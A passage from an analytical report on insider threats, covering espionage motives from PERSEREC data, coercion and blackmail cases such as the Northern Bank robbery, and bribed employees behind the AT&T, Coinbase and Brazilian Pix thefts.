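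| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided loyalties | 17 people (17%) | 18 people (14%) | 30 people (22%) |
| Disgruntlement | 17 (17%) | 22 (17%) | 20 (15%) |
| Ingratiation | 6 (6%) | 12 (9%) | 22 (16%) |
| Recognition or ego | 2 (2%) | 7 (5%) | 18 (13%) |
| Thrills | 10 (10%) | 10 (8%) | 5 (4%) |

Ingratiation and recognition increased most steeply, but almost entirely as minor motives. Ingratiation was a strong motive for five, seven and seven people in the three groups, and recognition was a strong motive for none, one and one. Coders recorded more motives per person in the newer cases, perhaps because those cases are better documented. Some earlier spies may have wanted recognition just as much without anyone recording it.

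### How far divided loyalties have really risen

Besides the wider definition of espionage in the newest group, Herbig gives two reasons for the increase. Travel and the internet make it easier to keep up foreign ties, and more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs.

The wider definition could in principle explain the whole rise. About 15 of the 67 people in the newest group committed something other than classic espionage. If divided loyalties were the strong motive for all 15, that was true of only nine of the other 52 (17%), about the same share as in the 1980s. That is unlikely, but the real increase is probably smaller than the headline increase.

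With groups this small, the percentages also change a lot between editions. Wilson (2012), in *Reversal Theory*, cites the 2008 PERSEREC report for the figure that 57% of spies since 1990 acted solely from divided loyalties. In Herbig's 2017 figures, nine people in the newest group did, which is 13% of that group, or 41% of the 22 people in it who had only one motive.

Naturalised citizens account for part of the rise. They make up 34% of the newest group (23 people), about twice their share in the 1980s, and 17 of the 23 had divided loyalties to some degree. But divided loyalties also became more common among spies born in the United States, from 10 of 62 in the 1980s to 13 of 44 after 1990. These figures cover only people who committed an offence, so they cannot show how likely naturalised citizens in general are to spy.

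### Belief and loyalty to another country

People who spy from belief get to help a country or cause, and many feel they are doing right. Herbig finds that they often talk about helping and play down the harm. Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, said at her sentencing in 2002 that she "felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself". Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn, who spied for Cuba for three decades without taking money, gave a similar explanation.

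A recruiter may have to offer very little to someone who already feels loyal to the recruiter's country. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal in New Jersey, had grown up in British Palestine and fought for Israel's independence. Between 1979 and 1985, Yosef Yagur, a science adviser at the Israeli consulate in New York, telephoned him with the titles of documents he wanted. Kadish took about 150 documents home from the arsenal's classified library, and Yagur photographed them in the basement. Kadish took no money, although Herbig mentions hints that someone quietly looked after him later.

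Yagur was also one of the handlers of Jonathan Pollard, a naval intelligence analyst. When the authorities arrested Pollard in November 1985, Yagur fled to Israel and Kadish's spying ended. The FBI did not arrest Kadish until 2008. He had stayed friends with Yagur and telephoned him after the arrest, and Yagur told him to lie to the FBI. Kadish lied at first, then pleaded guilty. The judge fined him $50,000 but did not send him to prison.

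Unpaid spies have no unexplained spending that an investigator might notice, and they can go undetected for a long time. Montes evaded detection for 17 years, according to The Cipher Brief's *Book Review* of a memoir by Peter Lapp, a former FBI agent who worked on her case. Global Liberty Alliance's *How the FBI Helped Nab the Notorious Spy* dates her arrest to ten days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. She received a 25-year sentence and left prison in January 2023. Such cases probably make ideological spies seem to last longer than they usually do, because people remember the longest careers best.

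### Offering secrets over a political disagreement

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, where his colleagues worked to catch spies. ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reports that in March 2025 he emailed a foreign government that he considered friendly. He wrote that he did not "agree or align with the values of this administration" and offered classified material in support of values that he said the United States had once stood for. He was caught less than three months later.

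The FBI opened its operation after a tip, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. Laatsch had attached photographs of his government identity cards with his name and face blacked out, but other details on one card identified him. An undercover FBI agent then wrote to him, posing as a representative of the foreign government. On 1 May he left a thumb drive in a park, and the FBI collected it and found nine documents on it. Cameras at his workplace filmed him copying out notes and hiding them in his socks. The FBI arrested him on 29 May.

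Volunteers like Laatsch have to show they are genuine, which makes it hard to stay anonymous. Wilder (2017), in *Why Spy Now?*, says intelligence officers rarely work with an anonymous source for long, because they need to know whether the information is true and the contact is safe. Offering secrets to a friendly government may add to the danger, since that government may value its relations with Washington more than the documents.

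Gokmen (2026), in *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info*, reports that Laatsch also hoped to gain citizenship of the other country and said he did not need "material compensation", though he was not opposed to other rewards. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and could receive a life sentence in January 2027.

PERSEREC's coders would find his motive hard to classify. Disgruntlement does not quite fit, because he objected more to a government's policies than to his treatment at work. He claimed to be defending American values, but his wish to become a citizen of another country points towards divided loyalties.

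### Grievance

Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work. It was the only motive for 11 people in her data and the primary motive for another 16. Charney and Irvin stress that the injustice may be imaginary, as long as the person believes it is real and feels it personally. They add that people who spy out of anger at their agency often still consider themselves patriots and say they never meant to damage the country.

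An aggrieved insider gets revenge, and presumably the satisfaction of finding someone who takes their side. A recruiter can easily offer sympathy but has little control over what the insider does next. Revenge may take only one damaging act, after which the insider has no particular reason to continue.

Some people take revenge only after they have lost their jobs. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, cite a finding that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage incidents against information systems in critical infrastructure. They also describe a chief information officer who was dismissed for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he launched hacking attacks on the company. After investigators caught him, he blamed the rude and humiliating way security staff had treated him, though an explanation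 given after the fact may be unreliable.

Trouble at work is common among spies too. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one negative event at work before they gave a foreign government controlled or classified information. The definition included poor performance reviews, stressful workplaces and problems with colleagues. Most people who have worked for several years could probably report at least one, so 92% may not be unusually high.

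### Ego and the wish to please

In Herbig's study, recognition can mean public rewards, such as promotion or a better job, or the private satisfaction of acting as an expert or adviser to someone powerful. A recruiter can provide that satisfaction by asking for the insider's opinion.

James Fondren, the retired Air Force officer who sold reports to a Chinese contact, was trying to start a consulting business when his friend Tai Shen Kuo suggested that he write opinion papers. Kuo then took him to China, where they played golf with the contact. The business never found another client. Herbig thinks Fondren's motive was money, perhaps mixed with recognition, and a paying client would have offered him both. The arrangement ended after the FBI, which was watching Kuo, happened to arrest him at Fondren's house and began to investigate Fondren.

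Robert Hanssen, the FBI official who mailed his offer to a Soviet embassy official's home, is a well-known example of ego mixed with money. Herbig counts him among the spies who wanted money, but also says he thrived on beating the system. Shaw and Sellers report that he hacked into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. Hanssen got the satisfaction of beating the system from deceiving his colleagues, so a buyer did not have to provide it. The authorities caught him in 2001, more than 15 years after he sent the letter.

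People who start spying for excitement may continue mainly out of fear. Charney and Irvin summarise Project Slammer, a US government study that began with psychological testing and long interviews of 30 imprisoned spies. Its 1990 interim report found that the initial thrill of deceiving people faded and the stress grew, but that spies were afraid to stop because the punishment would be so severe.

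Ingratiation is harder to separate from ordinary affection or a wish to help. Rosario Ames, Virginia Baynes and Marjorie Mascheroni helped husbands or lovers who were spying. Frederick Hamilton thought sharing information would help prevent a war between Ecuador and Peru. Someone who spies to please another person may lose that motive if the relationship ends, for instance when a case officer moves on.

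### Three psychological accounts

Charney sees a fear of failure behind the wish for money, and this fear is part of his broader account of espionage. In a passage that Herbig quotes, he argues that what matters is whether a person "feels like a failure to the point of it being intolerable", which he believes applies particularly to men. He then describes ten stages that a spy passes through, from the first motive to the act.

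Charney's interviews with Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan may have revealed feelings that court records leave out. But three men are a small sample, and spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. His account also fits Montes and the Myerses less obviously, since they said they acted from conviction. He could reply that their conviction hid a private sense of failure, but if he can say that about any stated motive, it is hard to see what case would prove him wrong.

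Wilder's account has three elements, and she considers all of them necessary: a vulnerable personality, a personal crisis, and an opportunity, by which she means a safe customer for the secrets. She says that psychologists who study spies consistently find four characteristics:

- psychopathy, which includes thrill-seeking and a predatory approach to other people;
- narcissism, with its egoism and sense of entitlement;
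- immaturity, in the sense of confusing fantasy with fact;
- grandiosity, which she says the other three have in common.

The elements can make one another worse. A person with these traits may lose a job or a marriage through their own behaviour, and the resulting crisis then further damages their already poor judgement. Wilder thinks the internet has had its greatest effect on opportunity, because an insider can now find a buyer or a publisher online. She also thinks anonymous online groups can encourage bad behaviour, and cites surveys in which people who named trolling as their favourite online activity scored highest for narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and a manipulative trait called Machiavellianism. These findings are about internet trolls and do not show that such groups turn cleared staff into spies.

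Her idea of a crisis is also very broad, ranging from a looming bankruptcy that colleagues can see to a silent rage that nobody notices. Since a spy with no visible crisis might have had a hidden one, it would be hard to find a spy who contradicted the theory.

Shaw and Sellers add the employer to the picture. Their critical-path model has four elements, which tend to build up in roughly this order:

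1. Personal predispositions, such as a psychiatric disorder, poor social skills, a history of breaking rules or risky contacts.
2. Stress, whether personal, professional or financial.
3. Behaviour that worries colleagues, such as security violations or unreported foreign travel.
4. A poor response from the organisation, which may ignore the problem or make it worse with a clumsy investigation or dismissal.

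Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee, illustrates the role of stress. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He said he did most of his spying during the three years she was ill.

The model draws on more evidence than Charney's interviews, including academic studies and detailed case reports. Shaw and Sellers apply it to Benedict Arnold, who betrayed the American side in 1780; Chelsea Manning, who gave classified files to WikiLeaks; and Aaron Alexis, who attacked colleagues at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013. All three had already acted, however, so researchers knew which earlier behaviour to look for. One of the warning signs Shaw and Sellers list for Montes is that she reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. A colleague who did not know she was a spy could have thought of many innocent explanations.

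They also write that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". Case studies of offenders cannot establish this. To test it, researchers would have to assess many employees in advance, then see whether any who seemed well adjusted later did harm.

### Why most people with the same traits never spy

Wilder acknowledges that a great many people have some of the characteristics she describes and never do anything wrong. She thinks other qualities, such as empathy, logical thinking or an ability to imagine the consequences, usually keep those characteristics in check. Shaw and Sellers likewise say that only a small minority of people with the predispositions act on them, and that good management or other protective factors can stop someone who is moving towards doing so.

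Shaw and Sellers mention Montes's father's outspoken support for Puerto Rican independence and her student year in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her. Her brother Tito and sister Lucy had the same father and presumably a similar upbringing, but Tito became an FBI special agent and Lucy an FBI language analyst, according to Burgess, who says that Montes's spying took them completely by surprise.

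Even a trait that is very common among spies is a poor way to find one. Shaw and Sellers cite a study of 24 convicted American spies, of whom 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Suppose that one in ten cleared employees has such difficulties, and that one in 100,000 is a spy, the upper limit in Taylor and Snow's estimate. Then the chance that an employee with an alcohol problem is a spy is:

(20 ÷ 24) × (1 ÷ 100,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) ≈ 1 in 12,000

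The one-in-ten figure is invented, but a more accurate one would not change the conclusion much. With these numbers, an employee with a drinking problem is about eight times as likely as the average employee to be a spy, but for every spy with a drinking problem, almost 12,000 employees with drinking problems are innocent.

According to Charney and Irvin, Carson Eoyang argued in a 1994 analysis that any method based on personal traits will flag innocent people and miss some spies. He contrasted this with studying the situations in which espionage is most likely. Wilson objects to the idea of fixed traits because people want different things at different times. She suggests that spies may have become stuck in certain states of mind, such as rebelliousness, that healthy people move in and out of. But she could not test any spies herself, so she relied on biographies, government studies and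 what spies had told reporters and investigators.

Project Slammer offers some support for paying attention to changes in people's lives. It found that spies usually considered espionage only after they held a position of trust. Earlier vetting could not have uncovered an intention that did not yet exist, but help during a later crisis might have kept it from forming.

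## Coercion and blackmail

Very few of the Americans in the PERSEREC database were forced to spy by means such as compromising photographs or threats against a relative. Coercion was the strong motive for five of the 68 people who started spying before 1980, and for nobody who started later. The table shows Herbig's counts of coerced spies and of spies known to have relatives abroad, whom a foreign government might be able to threaten.

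| Began spying | Coercion a strong motive | Coercion a motive of any strength | Known to have relatives abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 5 of 68 people | 7 of 68 people | 36 of 68 people |
| 1980–1989 | 0 of 74 | 2 of 74 | 18 of 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 0 of 67 | 2 of 67 | 31 of 67 |

Of the five people in the first group for whom coercion was a strong motive, four had no other recorded motive, while the four coerced people in the later groups all had a motive stronger than coercion. If coercion had been equally likely to be a strong motive in every group, the chance of all five cases falling in the first would be about one in 300. The decline in coercion as a strong motive is therefore probably real, even though there are very few cases.

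### Why so few American spies were coerced

Herbig gives two reasons for the decline. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could threaten the relatives of people living in the West, but they lost that leverage after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Growing legal and social acceptance of homosexuality also made it harder to blackmail people by threatening to reveal that they were gay.

Neither explanation fits the timing well. Herbig dates these changes mainly to the 1990s, but coercion was already rare among people who began spying in the 1980s, when the Wall was still standing. Part of the reason may be that the number of spies with known relatives abroad halved in the 1980s (last column of the table), so fewer spies had family a foreign government could threaten. That number rose again after 1990 but coercion did not return, which fits Herbig's point about the Wall. However, her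 counts do not show which countries the relatives lived in.

Coercion may also be a poor way to run a spy. If coerced people look for a way out, as Charney and Irvin expect, some of them should confess. Herbig's figures on how the authorities caught spies offer little support for this. The first group had the most coerced people, seven, but only four of its 66 known methods of detection were confessions. Even if all four confessions came from coerced people, the other three were caught by some other method or by one that has not been made public. The evidence is weak because the authorities usually keep their methods secret.

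Intelligence services may prefer willing recruits for the same reason, and because someone acting under a threat has little incentive to give accurate information. Few coerced spies would appear in the record whether services avoided coercion or often tried it and failed.

The database omits people who refused, so it cannot show whether coercion was rarely tried or often failed. Caught spies have good reason to claim coercion, because it makes the crime look less blameworthy, yet coders recorded it for only 11 of the 209. Threats may have been common, but they seem to have produced few of the spies who were caught.

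In at least one recent European case, an Estonian officer was coerced into spying after a fabricated rape allegation in Russia, according to Breached.company's brief second-hand summary of 70 European convictions. If the account is accurate, a clean record did not protect the officer. The allegation was probably much more frightening in Russia, where the officer could be arrested and tried, than it would have been in Estonia, where Russian officials have no power of arrest.

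### The Northern Bank robbery

Armed criminals can gain that kind of power over someone for a few hours in almost any country. On 19 December 2004, a gang took over the homes of two employees of the Northern Bank in Belfast. According to the Independent Monitoring Commission (2005), which reported to the British and Irish governments on paramilitary groups, the gang threatened to seriously harm the men's families. The next day the men delivered about £26.5 million from the bank's headquarters. The gang then released them and their families.

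RTÉ reports that three masked men came to the home of Chris Ward, a Northern Bank employee, on the edge of Belfast. They drove him to the County Down home of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where two men posing as police officers were already waiting. *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*, in The Irish Times, reports that the families were held hostage while the key-holders for the bank's vault went to work. Splitting control of the vault between two people would not have stopped this gang, because it held both of their families.

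The gang needed the employees' cooperation for only one day. Once the money was gone, what they told the police mattered much less. A coerced spy has to keep delivering secrets for months or years, and has many chances to ask for help during that time.

This kind of robbery takes a lot of people. The gang had to guard hostages in two places some 20 miles apart while others collected the cash and got rid of it. The commission thought the planning had been long and careful, and concluded that the Provisional IRA was responsible, which the IRA denied. It also blamed the IRA for two other robberies that autumn that involved abductions, one at a shop in Strabane and one of a lorry-load of cigarettes worth about £2 million. An established paramilitary group could evidently repeat the method, but a small group with money and few members would probably find it easier to pay an insider.

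Prosecutors later accused Ward of being the gang's inside man. The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses* says a vital part of their case was that he had somehow helped bring about a late change to the staff roster so that he would be at work that day. Prosecution counsel acknowledged that the case rested on circumstantial evidence. In October 2008, the prosecution offered no further evidence and the court found Ward not guilty.

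An employee acting under threat may do the same things as a willing accomplice, so investigators have good reason to consider both possibilities. But employees who expect to become suspects may be slower to report a threat to the police.

### Threats from criminal hackers

Hackers can threaten employees remotely. Microsoft describes a group it calls Octo Tempest, which phoned and texted people and used home addresses, family names and threats of violence to make them share their logins. The Record describes messages in which the group threatened to send gunmen to attack an employee and his wife. The group also threatened to share information that could get an employee fired.

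Threatening an employee by text is far easier than holding a family hostage, but it gives the hackers much less control, because the employee can call the police and the employer can disable the login within minutes. Microsoft says the group made such threats only "in rare instances".

Another gang, Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, seems to have used threats only to demand payment, after getting in by deception. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in January 2026 its members phoned employees, pretended to be IT staff and tricked them into giving up their logins. After stealing a company's data, the gang threatened executives and harassed their children. It also made false reports of bombs or hostages to send armed police to executives' homes or offices, a practice known as swatting. Tricking employees helps the hackers because someone who doesn't know anything is wrong has no reason to raise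 the alarm.

The gang's known members come from The Com, a loose online network that the FBI (2025) believes has thousands of current or recent members, many of them minors. Their crimes include SIM swapping, extortion and physical violence, so an employee cannot safely assume that a threat is empty. Hackers have used such tactics before; Seriously Risky Business notes that the US Cyber Safety Review Board found them swatting cybersecurity professionals and their families.

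Surveys by the security company Semperis suggest that threats are common in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. According to its *Ransomware Risk Report*, 37% of attacks involved threats against staff members' friends or family. *Ransomware gangs threaten Australian executives & families* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 41% of attacks in Australia involved psychological intimidation or physical threats. Among Australian organisations that reported threats, the attackers carried them out in 53% of cases.

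Some of the Australian figures are hard to believe. Of the attacks that involved threats, 47% included a physical intrusion at a home or office. That is almost one in five of all ransomware attacks, which seems very high for criminals who can work entirely online. Semperis also sells protection against such attacks and relied on what security executives told it. Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how often hackers coerce an employee into giving them access, because most of these threats were probably meant to make a company pay.

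### How a first favour becomes a threat

An insider can also create material for blackmail by agreeing to a small request. Tai Shen Kuo began by asking Gregg Bergersen, the Pentagon weapons analyst, for public reports and plans, then asked for restricted or classified documents. He also paid for their trips to Las Vegas and Bergersen's gambling there. Herbig does not say that Kuo threatened Bergersen, and Kuo may not have needed to, because Bergersen came to believe he would go to jail if he were caught.

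This changes the choice for the employee in the earlier example, who earns $70,000 a year and put the expected cost of selling secrets at $225,000. Suppose they have since accepted a small fee for a minor internal document. The recruiter now demands secrets for nothing and threatens to tell the employer about the fee. The employee thinks the recruiter is 90% likely to carry out the threat, and dismissal would cost them $280,000, or four years' pay.

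| Choice | Expected cost to the employee |
|---|---|
| Hand over the secrets | $225,000 |
| Refuse and say nothing | $252,000 |
| Report the demand and lose the job | $280,000 |
| Report the demand and keep the job, with a $10,000 penalty | $10,000 |

If the employer dismisses everyone who admits a breach, the employee loses least by handing over the secrets, and the recruiter gets, without paying, what the employee would not have sold for $200,000 before. Reporting the demand becomes by far the best choice if the employee can do so and keep the job, and the recruiter's threat then loses most of its force.

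The table also makes giving in look better than it is, because the employee would then have a much more serious crime to hide. Allison Nixon, a researcher who tracks Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, says the gang promises to delete stolen data if victims pay but gives them no way to check that it has. An employee is no better able to check a recruiter's promise to keep quiet, and nothing prevents the recruiter from making another demand.

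These numbers are invented, and an employer can offer only limited leniency. It can promise not to dismiss someone for handing over a telephone directory, but not for selling classified documents, and it cannot promise that prosecutors will not bring charges. Staff would also have to know about the policy and believe it before anyone threatened them. The $10,000 penalty matters because without it an employee could take a recruiter's money, report it and lose nothing.

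This could help an employee whose blackmailer threatens to get them fired, as Octo Tempest did. It would not have helped the Northern Bank employees, who feared for their families rather than their jobs.

### Blackmail over homosexuality

An employer can sometimes remove a threat before anyone uses it. If it has a policy of dismissing people for being gay, anyone who discovers that an employee is gay can threaten that person's career. Ending the policy removes this threat for every gay employee, without the employer having to identify any blackmailers. Some employees may still fear how their families or neighbours would react, so changing the policy may not be enough without the wider social acceptance that Herbig describes.

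Her figures cannot show how much difference this made, because they do not separate threats to expose someone's sexuality from threats against relatives. The fall in coercion also began too early for changes in the 1990s to explain all of it.

The same reasoning applies to other things employees hide for fear of losing their jobs, such as debt or a drinking problem. An employer may still need to move someone with heavy gambling debts out of a sensitive post for a while. But if employees know that admitting a debt will not end their careers, a blackmailer who finds out about it has much less to threaten them with.

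## Paid employees in telecoms, banks and exchanges

Criminals can get into a company's systems by paying an employee instead of threatening one. Muhammad Fahd paid employees at AT&T, the American phone company, for about five years. Hackers later paid employees at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, and at C&M Software, which links small Brazilian banks to the central bank's payment network. The employees held fairly junior jobs, and each scheme cost its victims more than $100 million.

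### AT&T's call centre

In June or July 2012, a man calling himself Frank Zhang used Facebook to contact an employee of AT&T's call centre in Bothell, near Seattle. He offered the employee a large sum to secretly unlock phones and asked them to recruit colleagues. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, "Zhang" was Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada.

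At the time, AT&T subsidised its phones or sold them on instalments, and locked each one to its network. A customer with an unlocked phone could move to another network and stop paying. eWeek reports that support staff had a program for unlocking phones for customers who asked and met certain conditions. Fahd's recruits used it to unlock phones for people who did not qualify. According to The Record, Fahd funded the bribes by selling the unlocking service to the public through a website.

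The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019) describes how Fahd paid some of his first recruits to find other employees who would take money. These recruits already knew the people they approached, like the friends and relatives who bring in many American spies.

In April 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking procedure, and the employees Fahd had bribed left or lost their jobs. Fahd then hired a developer to write software that let him unlock phones from Pakistan. Bribed employees installed it on AT&T's computers. Until then, an employee had to handle each phone, but the software let Fahd do far more damage with one login and much less work.

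AT&T noticed a surge in unlocking requests that September. CDRinfo says the company traced many of them to two employees' logins, and that these came within milliseconds of each other, faster than anyone can type. AT&T later sued three former employees and, according to GeekWire, accused one of them of offering a colleague $2,000 every two weeks, or $52,000 a year, to let the software run on her computer.

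AT&T had dismissed some of the people involved, but others still worked there and helped Fahd install new tools, and the scheme went on until 2017. An employer that catches one employee taking bribes therefore has good reason to assume there are more, and to ask that employee who introduced them to the person paying.

AT&T's original procedure seems to have relied on employees to judge honestly whether a customer qualified for an unlock. Later, staff could install unauthorised software on work computers, and apparently no limit stopped a single login from sending requests faster than a person could. A cap on unlocks per employee would have reduced the damage at both stages, whoever was using the login.

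AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and estimated that it lost $201.5 million, about $106 a phone, because customers stopped paying. Some of those customers would presumably have stopped paying anyway. Prosecutors said Fahd paid one employee $428,500 over five years. The authorities in Hong Kong arrested him in February 2018, he pleaded guilty in September 2020, and a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 12 years in prison. The judge said Fahd had continued the scheme after he knew about the investigation. Fahd was ordered to repay $200.6 million, and the bribed employees were ordered in their own cases to repay the remaining $877,000 or so.

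### Coinbase's outsourced support staff

Coinbase has used support staff from TaskUs, an outsourcing company based in Texas, since 2017. TaskUs employees in Indore, India, often answered the emails customers sent to Coinbase. Weiss and Roberts (2025) report in *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* that TaskUs workers in India earned $500 to $700 a month. The writer Molly White cites pay of less than $5,000 a year for Coinbase's overseas support staff, which is lower and may describe a different contractor.

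Hackers paid some of these workers to copy customer records. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Coinbase Sued Over Bribed Workers’ Disclosure of User Data* (2025), the hackers obtained names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, the last four digits of social security numbers and parts of bank account numbers. They did not get passwords or private keys, the codes that control a customer's cryptocurrency, so the records alone were not enough to take money from an account.

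The records helped criminals pose more believably as Coinbase employees when they contacted customers and persuaded them to transfer their cryptocurrency. A person who claimed to be one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his group had bribed the support staff and collected the data, then passed it to people who specialised in deceiving customers. He said the groups had agreed to split the proceeds and belonged to The Com, the loose network whose members have also threatened employees. Two security researchers who had talked to him found him credible, but nobody has confirmed his identity.

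The bribed staff began copying data in December 2024 or earlier, and Coinbase found out quickly. In January, less than a month after Coinbase discovered the theft, TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked on the Coinbase account in Indore. TaskUs said it had identified two people who accessed the data illegally. *Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had tightened its fraud monitoring by the time the hackers made their demand.

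On 11 May 2025 Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have customer data and internal documents and demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered a matching reward for catching the thieves. It announced the breach on 15 May, four days before it was due to join the S&P 500 share index, as Fortune (2025) notes. The hackers may have hoped the company would pay to avoid bad publicity that week.

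Coinbase expected the breach to cost between $180 million and $400 million, including refunds to customers who had lost money. The hackers had data on more than 69,000 customers, under 1% of the total, so the estimate comes to roughly $2,600 to $5,800 per affected customer. Arab News' *Coinbase warns of up to $400 million hit from cyberattack* (2025) says the hackers had paid multiple contractors and employees outside the United States. A person familiar with the case told Weiss and Roberts that the hackers had also targeted other outsourcing companies, sometimes successfully.

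About four months passed between the layoffs in Indore and the ransom email. Coinbase had caught some of the people copying its records, but it could not recover the copies. A company can't cancel a customer's name and address the way it can cancel a stolen password, so after a theft it can do little except warn people and watch for fraud. A limit on how many accounts an employee could view without a customer's request would have restricted the copying itself, but Coinbase seems to have lacked a strict enough one.

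The layoffs may also have discouraged the remaining staff from reporting bribery. If TaskUs dismissed 226 people because of what two had done, an employee elsewhere who hears that a colleague has taken a bribe might expect to lose their own job by reporting it. Weiss and Roberts do not give the company's reasons for the layoffs, and TaskUs may have suspected more than two people.

One group of customers filed a proposed class action against Coinbase on the day of the announcement, and another sued TaskUs for negligence later that month. TaskUs called that claim meritless. The filings did not establish who was at fault.

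### C&M Software and the Brazilian banks

Pix is an instant payment system run by Brazil's central bank. Many small banks have no direct connection to it, so they pay an approved company such as C&M to connect them. Each bank's Pix payments go out from a reserve account it keeps at the central bank. C&M served almost 300 institutions, so someone able to misuse its systems might reach the reserves of many of them.

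In March 2025 a stranger approached João Nazareno Roque, an IT worker at C&M, in a bar in São Paulo. Roque told police he sold his login and password for R$5,000. In May he received another R$10,000 for entering commands that the hackers gave him. The two payments totaled about $2,700 (Greig, *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*).

LACNIC (2025), which allocates internet addresses in Latin America, published the security company Apura's reconstruction of the theft. At 2:03 a.m. on Monday 30 June, the thieves started to empty the reserve account of BMP, which provides banking services to other financial firms. Over the next five hours they made 166 transfers, totalling R$541 million, to 29 companies and 79 individuals. About half of the money went to a single small payment company.

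BMP found out at 4:00, when an employee of another bank telephoned to say that R$18 million had just arrived from BMP's account. BMP contacted C&M an hour later, but the transfers continued until 7:04. A cryptocurrency business had become suspicious at 0:18, when it saw an unusual rush of purchases. Its chief executive said it held back large sums and returned them. The rush came before the first transfer from BMP, so some of the money may have come from another victim.

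At least two other institutions reported losses, of R$104 million and R$49 million. Early estimates of total losses ranged from R$400 million to R$4 billion, but Estado de Minas' *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis* (2026) gives R$813 million, about $148 million at the time. Many C&M clients lost access to Pix for several days because the central bank disconnected the company while it investigated.

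C&M said that the thieves had got in with an employee's login and that it had found no technical flaw in its systems. Even if that is true, a junior employee's login should not have let them reach the reserves of several banks. According to LACNIC's report, the thieves probably also obtained the digital keys that banks used to sign their payments. C&M generally held copies of these keys. The central bank's system accepted the payments because they carried valid signatures and because it relied on each bank to have already checked for fraud.

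The experts quoted in Central Banking's *Brazil's 'biggest-ever' heist highlights cyber security gaps* blame the banks, and say that basic security measures there could have prevented the theft. A bank that received an alert about multimillion-real transfers at two in the morning would not have needed a phone call from another bank to discover the theft. The central bank later limited institutions that connect through companies like C&M to R$15,000 per transfer, the same amount Roque said he received. Under that limit, the thieves would have needed more than 36,000 transfers to take what they took from BMP.

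São Paulo police arrested Roque on 3 July 2025. About two weeks later, police arrested two people on suspicion of laundering some of the money and recovered cryptocurrency worth R$5.5 million. The central bank suspended seven institutions from Pix over suspected links to the stolen funds. BMP said it had recovered R$160 million, and Greig reports that the authorities froze R$270 million. These sums may overlap.

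Bank employees can also help criminals without giving anyone a password. In March 2026, Brazil's federal police carried out raids over a suspected fraud against the state-owned bank Caixa Econômica Federal. They allege that a criminal group recruited bank staff who entered false data in internal systems so that the group could withdraw and transfer money. Brasil 247's *Polícia Federal mira grupo ligado à Fictor em fraude* says the fraud may exceed R$500 million. Folha de Pernambuco's *Polícia Federal faz operação contra fraudes de R$ 500 milhões na Caixa* says police had 21 arrest warrants and had made ten arrests by the time it was published. Neither report says what the employees received.

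### Payment compared with loss

The last column of this table divides the victims' loss by what the recruiters paid insiders. Only AT&T and C&M have figures for both.

| Case | Payments to insiders | Loss | Loss divided by payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | $428,500 to one employee; hundreds of thousands of dollars in all | $201.5 million | About 200 to 470 |
| Coinbase | No figure | $180–400 million, by the company's estimate | Unknown |
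| C&M Software | R$15,000 to one employee | R$813 million | About 54,000 |
| Caixa | No figure | More than R$500 million, alleged | Unknown |

The figure for AT&T is a range because "hundreds of thousands" is vague. The company lost $470 for each dollar of bribes if Fahd paid only the one employee, and about $200 if he paid almost $1 million in all.

As a deliberately high guess, suppose the hackers had bribed 100 Coinbase support workers and paid each a full year's wages at the top rate, $8,400. They would have spent $840,000, less than half of one per cent of the lowest estimate of the cost to Coinbase.

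These ratios reflect the victims' exposure more than the criminals' profits. AT&T's loss consisted of unpaid customer bills, while Fahd earned only his fee for each phone. In Brazil, one investigator saw $30 million to $40 million of the stolen money converted into cryptocurrency. That is more than 11,000 times what Roque received but well below the $148 million the banks lost, and the criminals may not have kept all of the converted money.

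The bribes were also only part of what the crimes required. Fahd had to pay a software developer. LACNIC's report estimates that at least five people took part in the Brazilian theft, that they planned it for at least four months, and that they understood the country's payment system very well. They also needed accounts to receive the money, and whoever supplied these presumably wanted a share. Without these resources, someone who bought Roque's password for $2,700 could have done little with it.

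The typical ratio is probably much lower than those in the table, because bribes that lead to large losses are more likely to become public. A bribe that leads to a loss of $148 million makes headlines, but one that buys a useless password, or goes to someone who keeps the money and does nothing, probably does not. The cases still show that a very small payment can sometimes be enough, so an employer cannot assume that valuable access will be expensive to buy.

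The price seems to depend much more on the insider's circumstances than on the damage the access could cause. An employee who sells a password may not know what the buyer plans to do with it, and even one who does has little bargaining power if the buyer can get the same access from a colleague. The AT&T employee who received $428,500 was in a stronger position, because Fahd needed continuing help and the employee could see the volume of work. The payments averaged $85,700 a year, more than the $70,000 salary in the earlier example.

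### Why junior staff with wide access recur

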